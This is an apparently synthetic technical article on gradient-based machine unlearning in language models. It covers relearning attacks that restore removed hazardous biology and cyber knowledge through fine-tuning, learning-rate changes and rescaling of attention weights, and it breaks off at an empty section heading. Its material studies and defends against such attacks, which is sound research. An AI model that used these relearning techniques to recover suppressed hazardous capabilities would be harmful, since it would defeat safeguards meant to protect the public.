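# Gradient-based methods for making unlearned knowledge hard to relearn in neural networks

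## Unlearning, relearning and fine-tuning gradients

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained neural network, now usually a large language model. The knowledge might be someone's medical record, the text of a copyrighted novel or laboratory techniques for making a virus more dangerous. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would remove the knowledge, but few can afford this at the size of current models, so researchers make a comparatively small change to the trained model instead. But a short run of further training often brings the knowledge back, sometimes even when the new training data does not contain it. One family of methods tries to slow this relearning, without damaging the rest of the model, by changing or constraining the gradients used to update the model's weights during unlearning.

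### Training in brief

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. A language model has billions of them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a prompt $x$ with correct continuation $y$, the usual loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is near 1, and about 6.9 when it is one in a thousand.

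The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, has one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, more specific dataset.

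Researchers divide the data for unlearning into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence or knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set $D_r$, on which the model should perform as before. Nobody can list everything else a large pretrained model learned from, so the retain set is often a sample of general text. The forget loss $L_f(\theta)$ and the retain loss $L_r(\theta)$ are the average prediction losses on the two sets. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual ideal that the unlearned model should behave like a retrained model, which is one trained only on the retain set.

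### Four unlearning objectives

The most direct idea is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -L_f(\theta),$$

which pushes the forget loss up, on the reasoning that training once pushed it down. The trouble is that the forget loss has no ceiling. In a simple linear classifier, as Zhang and colleagues show, the gradient of this objective keeps a constant size even after the probability of the forgotten answer has fallen to almost zero, so the weights go on drifting at full speed with nothing left to unlearn. In their language-model experiments utility soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

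Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L_f(\theta) + \alpha\,L_r(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain data counts. The added term holds up performance on the retain set, though the ascent on the forget set remains unbounded.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the missing ceiling itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones:

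$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ compares the answer's present probability with its probability in the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient for each example equals that of gradient ascent times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}},$$

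which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of 0.18, and one at a hundredth gets 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero the damping disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For logistic regression on nearly unrelated inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, where gradient ascent moves them in proportion to the number itself.

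The factor $W$ is part of the unlearning objective but not the forget loss, so later fine-tuning on forget data uses the undamped gradient.

All three objectives so far act on output probabilities and leave it to the optimizer to find internal changes that produce them. Representation misdirection (RMU), which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts among the most widely used unlearning methods, goes for the internals directly. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to output the same meaningless activations there whenever it reads forget data. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the objective as

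$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the activation in the original model, $u$ a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed, and $c$ its scale. The left-hand term drags forget data towards the single point $c\,u$, and the right-hand term keeps retain data where it was. Only some of the lower layers change. The result works rather like a switch: once a hazardous concept turns up in a prompt, the activations of every later token come out distorted.

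### WMDP, TOFU and extraction strength

Two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write questions on biology, computer security and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and closely related topics, because publishing the dangerous material would itself be hazardous. The published version has 3,668 questions and introduces an unlearning method called RMU. An earlier version had 4,157 questions and used a forerunner of RMU called CUT, which pushed activations from those of an "expert" towards those of a "novice". For biology, the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of Wikipedia text, and the questions are not used in training. CUT lowered the biology score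 of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains made-up facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. A model first learns all of them by fine-tuning and then has to forget some, commonly 1, 5 or 10 percent. Because these authors exist nowhere else, anyone can get the retrained model by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model without the forget set, which isn't feasible for WMDP. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one item: besides *Promise by the Seine*, what is a famous book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti? The expected answer is *Le Petit Sultan*.

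Many TOFU experiments report extraction strength (ES). Take the correct answer, feed the model its opening tokens one at a time, and note the smallest number $k$ after which the model completes the rest exactly. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens,

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

ES is 0.25 if a model needs 15 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can complete the rest, and 1 if it needs none. ES requires exact wording, so a correct paraphrase gets no credit.

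### Suppressed knowledge comes back

A low score after unlearning shows only that the model no longer produces the answers. To test CUT further, Li, Pan and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick out the right answers. The probes did barely better than guessing, which the researchers took as evidence that CUT had done more than stop the model from answering. Deeb and Roger reply that such probes can miss information that is stored in the weights but doesn't appear in the activations. Fine-tuning is a more thorough test, and every objective described above did badly on it in early results.

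Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that lacked the answers. For WMDP, they took 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background and made sure no paragraph answered a test question. A language model then graded free-form answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. GradDiff lowered the score to 1.09, and relearning on the background paragraphs raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1 and rose to 5.08 after relearning. These runs used LoRA for unlearning, which trains small added matrices, and Hu and colleagues found this especially easy to reverse. Unlearning that changed all the weights could also be reversed. RMU resisted relearning somewhat better. Its multiple-choice performance returned easily, but they could not get the model to complete sentences again.

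On TOFU, the relearning data left out the book being tested. After gradient ascent, the model named *Tensor Law* as Al-Kuwaiti's other book, but after fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it again named *Le Petit Sultan*. Relearning succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when unlearning had stopped early, and less often when it had gone further. Longer relearning did not always help, and the success rate fell beyond 40 steps.

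A toy experiment suggests how fine-tuning on text that omits an unlearned answer can restore it. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, "Mark" returned in every test after 17 steps. It returned in 23 percent of tests with three repetitions and in none with one. They interpret this to mean that unlearning had made each name improbable but left the link between the two intact.

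Researchers still disagree about which properties of harmless text make it effective for relearning. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that grades relearning data by relevance, reports stronger recovery when that data overlaps more with the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the effect to shared sentence structure and only a limited part to shared topic.

One could still object that the relearning data taught the model something it then used to work out the test answers. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to exclude this. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, unlearned all of them, fine-tuned on four fifths (628 facts) and tested on the other 157. Since knowing the year of one event says nothing about the next, whatever the model recovers must have been in its weights all along. They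 report a recovery rate,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. The unlearned years still returned when RMU was strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25 percent, so the recovery was not due to the retain term limiting the unlearning.

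When Deeb and Roger instead used fine-tuning to teach the model random birthdays for random names, and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Guessing earns 25 percent on a four-choice question, so a rate below 35 percent means that the model recovered almost none of the facts. TOFU's facts also enter by fine-tuning, so a method may look more robust there than it would on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger note that they tried only one dataset of this kind. The broader conclusion has still held up. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed gradient-based unlearning up to the middle of 2026 and found no family of methods that matches a model retrained without the forget set.

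### Removal and resistance

Suppose an unlearned model recovers its knowledge after 50 steps of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger observe that the number means little by itself, because the knowledge might have been hiding in the weights or might simply be quick to learn. The missing baseline is a model that never saw the data. Let $T(\theta)$ be the number of steps that a fixed fine-tuning procedure needs, starting from weights $\theta$, to bring the forget loss down to a chosen level. Write $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model and $\theta_0$ for one that never saw the forget set. Papers on robust unlearning often run together two aims that this notation keeps apart:

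- Removal: the unlearned model relearns no faster than the model that never saw the data, $T(\theta_u) \geq T(\theta_0)$.
- Resistance: the unlearned model relearns more slowly than that, $T(\theta_u) > T(\theta_0)$, preferably by a wide margin.

Deeb and Roger define removal more strictly, without reference to relearning speed: a fact is gone if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had fully lost the date would have the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, removal is complete when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Resistance to relearning has no such end point, and one can claim it only against a given range of training procedures and a given budget. It also doesn't guarantee removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. A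 model could keep every fact it was meant to unlearn and merely be hard to fine-tune, so slow relearning alone is poor evidence that the facts are gone.

The right aim depends on where else the knowledge exists. Removal is enough for a private medical record, because someone without the record has nothing to fine-tune the model on. But anyone can collect published virology papers and fine-tune on them. Even a model that never saw virology will learn from those papers, so removal only makes the attacker teach the model from scratch.

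Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, aim directly for resistance and call their approach preemptive unlearning. They count an attack as successful only if the model acquires the forbidden capability and remains useful for ordinary work. They tested whether the standard objectives already provide resistance by taking a small model that had never seen certain TOFU authors, applying NPO or RMU to a few facts about each, and then fine-tuning it on other facts about the same people. Extraction strength on those other facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU. Both objectives had lowered the scores at release but left the model able to learn the facts through fine-tuning.

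### Who relearns

The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. A user can choose the data, optimizer and learning rate, try hundreds of combinations in private, and remove any filter the developer placed around the model. In 2026, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed models, but the gap is small enough that the knowledge they contain matters.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has less freedom. As Hu and colleagues note, the customer uploads data and the company that owns the model does the training. The company keeps the weights, so it can inspect the data or, as Li, Pan and colleagues propose, unlearn the hazardous material again before serving the customized model.

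A model's owner can also revive unlearned knowledge by accident. A hospital might adapt an unlearned model to its own paperwork, or a developer might run another round of routine training, and neither would think to check whether the old knowledge had returned. *BLUR* treats this as a weakness in its own right, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Accidental relearning is much easier to defend against than a deliberate attack, since nobody is searching for the settings that bring the knowledge back. A method that fails against a determined user of open weights may therefore still be good enough here.

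## What determines how fast forgotten knowledge returns

Fine-tuning a model to recover unlearned knowledge is gradient descent on the forget loss. The number of steps needed depends on how much each step lowers that loss. For small steps, a Taylor expansion approximates this decrease from the gradient and curvature of the loss at the unlearned weights.

### One step of fine-tuning

Let $g_f = \nabla L_f(\theta)$ be the forget gradient and $g_r = \nabla L_r(\theta)$ the retain gradient. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the forget loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. TU Berlin's *Newton Method & Steepest Descent*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard expansion for a small change $\delta$ in the weights:

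$$L_f(\theta+\delta) \approx L_f(\theta) + g_f\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

A relearning step has $\delta = -\eta g_f$, so

$$L_f(\theta-\eta g_f) \approx L_f(\theta) - \eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_f^\top H g_f.$$

At a fixed learning rate, the first-order gain from a relearning step is proportional to the square of the forget gradient's length, so halving the length cuts the gain to a quarter.

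With the curvature term included, the loss changes by $-\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2(1-\eta\lambda/2)$, where $\lambda = g_f^\top H g_f/\lVert g_f\rVert^2$ is the curvature along the step. If $\lambda$ is positive, the best learning rate is $1/\lambda$, which lowers the loss by $\lVert g_f\rVert^2/(2\lambda)$. Any learning rate above $2/\lambda$ raises the loss, so strong positive curvature requires small steps. If $\lambda$ is negative, the slope steepens along the step, and the loss falls by more than the gradient alone predicts.

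Slope and curvature also matter when someone rounds an unlearned model's weights to save memory. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) analyses this case in terms of both and proposes lowering them. Low curvature helps here because rounding errors don't follow the gradient. High positive curvature can help against gradient descent, so a defender may have to choose between resisting rounding and resisting fine-tuning.

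Fine-tuning on forget data also changes the retain loss, and fine-tuning on retain data changes the forget loss. To first order,

$$L_r(\theta-\eta g_f) \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\, g_r\cdot g_f, \qquad L_f(\theta-\eta g_r) \approx L_f(\theta) - \eta\, g_f\cdot g_r.$$

The sign of the inner product between the gradients on forget and retain data predicts how training on one affects the other. If it is positive, relearning the knowledge also improves the rest of the model, and fine-tuning only on retain data brings the knowledge back by accident. If it is negative, relearning reduces the model's utility, and fine-tuning on retain data pushes the knowledge further away. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) derives these effects for single examples and extends them to batches. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a similar inner product, but only to predict the direction and ordering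 of a single step's effects, since the gradients change as training continues.

So a defender can try to change the length of the forget gradient, its alignment with the retain gradient, or the curvature of the forget loss. Whoever does the fine-tuning chooses the learning rate $\eta$.

### Alignment with the retain data

Positive alignment also makes unlearning harder, because raising the forget loss then tends to raise the retain loss. Chen, Niu and colleagues work out when this damage is unavoidable. To first order, an unlearning update of length at most $R$ can raise the forget loss by at most $R\lVert g_f\rVert$, which it does by moving along $g_f$. If the update must also not raise the retain loss, their condition lowers this maximum to $R\lVert g_f\rVert\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients and is less than 90 degrees. With a cosine of 0.8, the defender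 can achieve 60 percent of the original maximum without raising the retain loss.

Cosines in real networks can be much worse. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports 0.990 for a convolutional network and 0.999 for a ResNet, both image-recognition designs. The free shares at those values are about 14 percent and between 4 and 5 percent, respectively. The networks had not yet "grokked", or gone through the late jump in generalization that sometimes follows very long training. In the same paper, gradients were closer to perpendicular after grokking, but few developers could train a large language model that long just to make unlearning easier.

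Relearning experiments on language models fit the expansion fairly well. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) took models unlearned by representation misdirection and fine-tuned them on WMDP forget text, WMDP retain text or general Wikipedia text. A small number of samples from either WMDP set fully restored the knowledge, but the Wikipedia text did not. This is expected if related text has a positive inner product with the forget data and unrelated text has one near zero. It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on biology also restored the cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa. Perhaps unlearning had distorted the activations for both domains similarly, so that correcting one also corrected the other. If so, part of the alignment comes from the unlearning itself, and a defender has to measure it at the unlearned weights.

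*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared relearning data more systematically on TOFU. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over the three forget-set sizes.

| Method | After unlearning | Relearning on retain data | Relearning on forget data | Relearning on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
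| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

The retrained model is the control. Training on the forget set moved it only to 0.081, so these attacks were too short to teach the facts from scratch. Most of what the other models regained must therefore have remained in them after unlearning.

After gradient ascent, fine-tuning on retain data restored more of the forgotten knowledge than fine-tuning on forget data did. The expansions allow this, because a retain step lowers the forget loss by more than a forget step at the same learning rate whenever $\lVert g_r\rVert\cos\varphi > \lVert g_f\rVert$. Gradient ascent had cut utility to 0.199, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model, and fine-tuning on retain data returned it to 0.598. The retain loss was therefore probably steep after gradient ascent, which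 would make $\lVert g_r\rVert$ large. The comparison doesn't include the gradients, so this explanation is a guess. The same reversal appeared in the 3B version of the model, although NPO did better there, and its score rose only from 0.082 to 0.108 after fine-tuning on retain data.

### Why suppressing an answer leaves a strong gradient

Unlearning that makes the right answer improbable does nothing in itself to shorten the forget gradient. A language model's last layer produces a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is

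$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{correct}}} = p - 1.$$

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the target distribution. The derivative for the correct token is therefore its probability minus 1, and the derivative for every other token is that token's probability. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent, the derivative for that answer is $-0.1$. Once unlearning has lowered the probability to one in a thousand, the derivative is $-0.999$. Fine-tuning on the answer then pushes its logit up about ten times as strongly as before unlearning, which is close to the maximum.

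Suppressing an answer more deeply delays relearning somewhat. The loss gradient on the answer's logit never exceeds 1 in size, so each relearning step raises the logit by roughly the same amount until the answer becomes likely again. Getting from one in a million to even odds takes about twice as many steps as getting there from one in a thousand, if nothing else about the model differs. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found relearning less successful when unlearning had gone further. But the delay grows only logarithmically as the probability falls, and gradient ascent wrecked utility by pushing the forget loss ever higher.

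The gradient with respect to the weights has another factor. Let $r$ be the vector of logit derivatives and $J$ the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each logit. By the chain rule,

$$g_f = J^\top r, \qquad \lVert g_f\rVert^2 = r^\top J J^\top r = r^\top K r.$$

The matrix $K = JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a gradient step on the weights changes the logits. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses a decomposition of this kind to study how training on one example changes the prediction for another. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies one to vision-language models, with separate factors for the logit error, the kernel, and the sensitivity of the prediction.

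After suppression, $r$ is close to full length, so the defender can make the forget gradient short only by changing the path back through the network so that $K$ is small in the direction of $r$. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is the signal backpropagated to output $i$ times the activation $x_j$ of input $j$. If either is zero, the weight doesn't move. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues infer that an edit to weights whose inputs are active on forget data and inactive on retain data should survive fine-tuning on retain data, because those weights get no gradient from it. They add that the argument is local and weakens once the attacker has forget data, which activates the inputs again.

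Ordinary unlearning may make the changes that are easiest to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) analyses a linearized network, in which the kernel stays constant during training. In this network, unlearning acts mostly along the few directions that account for most of the variation in the model's activations on forget data, and relearning reverses changes along those directions most easily. The proof assumes that the relearning data has the same dominant directions, which is reasonable for an attacker with similar text but not for every user.

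*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how little suppression can achieve. In a controlled test, the researchers edited a model to suppress a memorized secret, then ran gradient descent on the secret until its probability passed 90 percent. This took two steps in the unedited model, one after an edit to the attention layer's value matrix, and three after an edit to the feedforward block. A probe could still read the secret from the edited model's activations with a score of 1.000.

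### Same output, different gradient

Two weights are enough to show how the path back through a network affects relearning. Let a model output the product $ab$, let the forgotten answer be 1, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

At $(a,b) = (2,0)$ and at $(0.1,0)$ the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Nobody who only queried the two models could tell them apart. The gradient is $(ab-1)(b,a)$, which is $(0,-2)$ at the first point and $(0,-0.1)$ at the second. With $\eta = 0.1$:

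- From $(2,0)$, one step raises $b$ to 0.2. The output becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.18.
- From $(0.1,0)$, one step raises $b$ to 0.01. The output becomes 0.001 and the loss falls only to 0.499.

A small weight $a$ slows relearning through $b$ because it reduces both the gradient with respect to $b$ and the effect that a change in $b$ has on the output.

But the attacker can set $\eta = 40$, which is 400 times larger. From $(0.1,0)$, $b$ then rises to 4, the output becomes 0.4 and the loss is again 0.18. This works because the curvature along the step is also 400 times smaller, at 0.01 compared with 4 at $(2,0)$. The best possible step from either point brings the loss to zero. The lecture slides from TU Berlin make the related general point that the length of a gradient depends on the scale of the weights, whereas a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, does not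 have this problem.

Taking more steps also restores the knowledge. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent gets from $(0.1,0)$ to a loss of 0.18 in about 30 steps, though at the rate of the first step it would take about 320. A one-step analysis does not capture this acceleration, which happens because once $b$ is nonzero, $a$ also has a gradient, and as each weight grows it increases the gradient of the other.

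Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, built the same situation into a language model. They froze Pythia-160M, a small open model, and added a trainable matrix, initially zero, for sorting news stories into four categories. They scaled a fixed layer in front of the matrix by a factor $s$. All versions gave identical outputs at the start, but the gradient was proportional to $s$. With the same learning rate $\eta$ for every version, the median run reached 70 percent accuracy after 1 step at $s=1$, 11 steps at $s=0.125$ and 306 steps at $s=0.02$. At $s=0.015$, none of the five runs reached 70 percent within 500 steps. Training at scale $s$ is equivalent to training at scale 1 with learning rate $\eta s^2$, so an attacker who divides the learning rate by $s^2$ exactly reproduces the run at $s=1$. Changing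 the learning rate fails to help only at $s=0$, where the gradient vanishes.

A small gradient therefore protects against relearning only if large steps damage other parts of the model. Suppose the two-weight model has a third weight $c$ with retain loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2$, and the attacker also trains on retain data to keep the model useful. Each step multiplies the error in $c$ by $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 40$, that factor is $-39$, so an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1.5 in two steps. The retain loss limits this attacker to learning rates below 2. An attacker who can change the training procedure can avoid this limit by freezing $c$ or giving $b$ its own learning rate.

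Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, incidentally removes part of the protection. It divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's gradient size, so its first step moves $b$ by about $\eta$ however small the gradient is. In the two-weight example with $\eta = 0.1$, the gain from $(2,0)$ is about 320 times the gain from $(0.1,0)$ under plain gradient descent, but only about 18 times under Adam. The remaining difference comes from the effect of $a$ on the output.

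### A bound on the gain from one step

Li, Wang and colleagues put the link between gradient and relearning into a formal bound, their Proposition 3.1. Let $F(\theta)$ be a differentiable score of the forbidden capability, and let $g_a$ be the gradient of the attacker's fine-tuning loss at the released weights. Choose a subspace $V$ of weight directions, and write $P_V g_a$ for the part of the attacker's gradient that lies in it. After one gradient step with a small enough learning rate, the increase in the score satisfies

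$$\Delta F \leq \eta\,L_F\,\lVert P_V g_a\rVert + O(\eta^2).$$

The proof assumes that, near the released weights, the score changes by at most $L_F$ per unit of movement and its gradient does not change abruptly. It also assumes that this gradient lies entirely in $V$ at the released weights, so directions outside $V$ have no first-order effect on the capability. Only the part of $g_a$ inside $V$ then contributes to the first-order gain, $-\eta\,\nabla F\cdot g_a$. Since the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, this gain is at most $\eta$ times the length of $\nabla F$ times the length of that part.

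Lowering $\lVert P_V g_a\rVert$ lowers the upper bound on the attacker's gain, but a high bound doesn't imply fast relearning, because a large gradient may point in a direction that barely improves the score. The assumption about $V$ is also trivially satisfied when $V$ is the whole weight space. The bound is useful to a defender who can find a small $V$ in advance and predict an unknown attacker's gradient within it. It covers only one small step, after which both the weights and the gradient change. The remainder, which the proof bounds by a constant times $\eta^2\lVert g_a\rVert^2$, depends on the attacker's whole gradient, so the bound doesn't limit an attacker who uses a large learning rate.

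Their example is a small network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One path, with weights $w_f$ and $u$, handles the forbidden input and outputs $w_f u$. Another path, with weight $w_r$, handles the retain input. They compare two releases, with $(w_f,u,w_r)$ equal to $(0,1,1)$ in the first and $(0,\delta,1)$ in the second, where $0 < \delta < 1$. Both output 0 on the forbidden input and 1 on the retain input. The attacker's gradient has length 1 for the first release and $\delta$ for the second, so a single step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the output on the forbidden input by $\eta$ and $\eta\delta^2$, respectively. With $\delta = 0.1$, the second increase is a hundred times smaller than the first.

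The example proves that networks with equal outputs can have unequal gradients. But an attacker can multiply the learning rate by $1/\delta^2$ without affecting the retain path, whose weight has no gradient on the forbidden input, so the example doesn't demonstrate resistance to relearning. If the forbidden unit's input were below zero, the unit's gradient would be zero, and Li, Wang and colleagues base their gradient-sealing algorithm on this.

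They also tested whether gradient paths matter in a real language model, Qwen3.5-2B. They fine-tuned a copy on a few facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and recorded which hidden units changed most. Then they fine-tuned the original on different facts about the same authors, blocking updates through the 10 percent of units in each layer that had changed most in the copy. Blocking didn't affect the model's outputs before fine-tuning, and they kept the overall length of each update the same as in an unblocked run. The gain in extraction strength fell by 24 percent, more than when they blocked the same number of random units. So these paths carry some of the learning, and one can find them beforehand with related data, but about three quarters of the gain still came through other paths.

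### Removing the information is not enough

Rosati and colleagues prove that meeting Deeb and Roger's standard for removal, zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, guarantees nothing about how long an attacker needs to relearn the answer.

Their counterexample is a model with one weight. The input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct output is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$ with $a = 0$. Its output is always 0, so the output carries no information about the answer. The developer could have set $a$ to zero without seeing any of the forbidden data, so the weight carries no information about that data either. The loss on any sample is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta = 1$ gives $a = 1$ and a loss of zero. One step is enough because the model already receives $x$ and lacks only the connection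 from input to output.

So no bound based on mutual information alone can guarantee that relearning takes more than one step from zero information, because the bound would have to hold for this model too. If the model outputs $abx$ instead, many settings of $a$ and $b$ give zero information, and relearning depends on which one it starts from. From $(a,b) = (0,1)$, a single step recovers everything. From $(0,0)$, the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves, although a small random nudge would free it because the point is a saddle, not a minimum.

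Relearning time can also vary even when no information has been lost. Rosati and colleagues train a single weight on one harmful example, placed at different positions among harmless ones. Each later harmless update shrinks the weight towards zero, but its sign still identifies the harmful label exactly. The earlier the harmful example appears, the higher the loss when the model is released and the longer relearning can take.

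Transformers have an exact symmetry in their attention layers, which compare tokens by multiplying vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged. But under gradient descent, the key weights then learn $\alpha^2$ times as fast as in the original model, and the query weights $\alpha^2$ times as slowly. Anyone who has the weights can do this rescaling in one pass, without any data.

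They applied it to two 6.9-billion-weight models from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with hazardous biology filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on WMDP biology questions in three separate runs, each with 293 steps of plain gradient descent and a different data order.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Median steps to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
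|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to reach 60 percent than the original filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once one allows for rescaling. Their runs don't establish this, because the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, and they never rescaled the unfiltered model in the direction that might speed it up. The faster filtered model also remained 6 points behind on held-out questions, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs. The experiment does undermine any claim of resistance based on one optimizer, one learning rate and the weights exactly as released.

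The same rescaling can also speed up relearning after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on news categories and then unlearned two of them. Relearning took 252 steps on average, compared with 75 for a copy that had never trained on the news data. The higher step count suggests that the unlearned model resists relearning, but the comparison is rough because the copy was also much worse at the retained categories. Rescaling queries and keys by 32 cut one unlearned model's relearning time from 280 steps to 25, even with the best of three learning rates chosen for each case.

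A guarantee would have to limit the progress of every permitted attack over its whole course, and neither the information in the weights nor the gradient at release can do that alone. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives bounds over many steps, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. The loss of a deep network generally does not have this shape.

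## Shrinking the gradient of the forget loss

Since the first-order gain from a relearning step grows with $\lVert g_f\rVert^2$, the most direct defense is to add this quantity to the objective that the developer minimizes during unlearning:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_r(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert g_f(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{sup}}$ is a term that suppresses the knowledge, such as gradient ascent or NPO, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gradient norm penalty.

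Thomas Kwa proposed the idea in a forum post, *An idea for removing knowledge from models*. He suggested fine-tuning the model on the unwanted capability, calculating along the way which weight changes would shrink the gradient, and adding up those changes. Applying the total to a copy of the model might then leave it with no useful gradients for fine-tuning. Kwa reported no experiments and guessed that the idea was already in the literature. A commenter pointed him to the fast gradient sign method, but that method raises the loss by changing a model's input rather than its weights.

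### Computing the penalty

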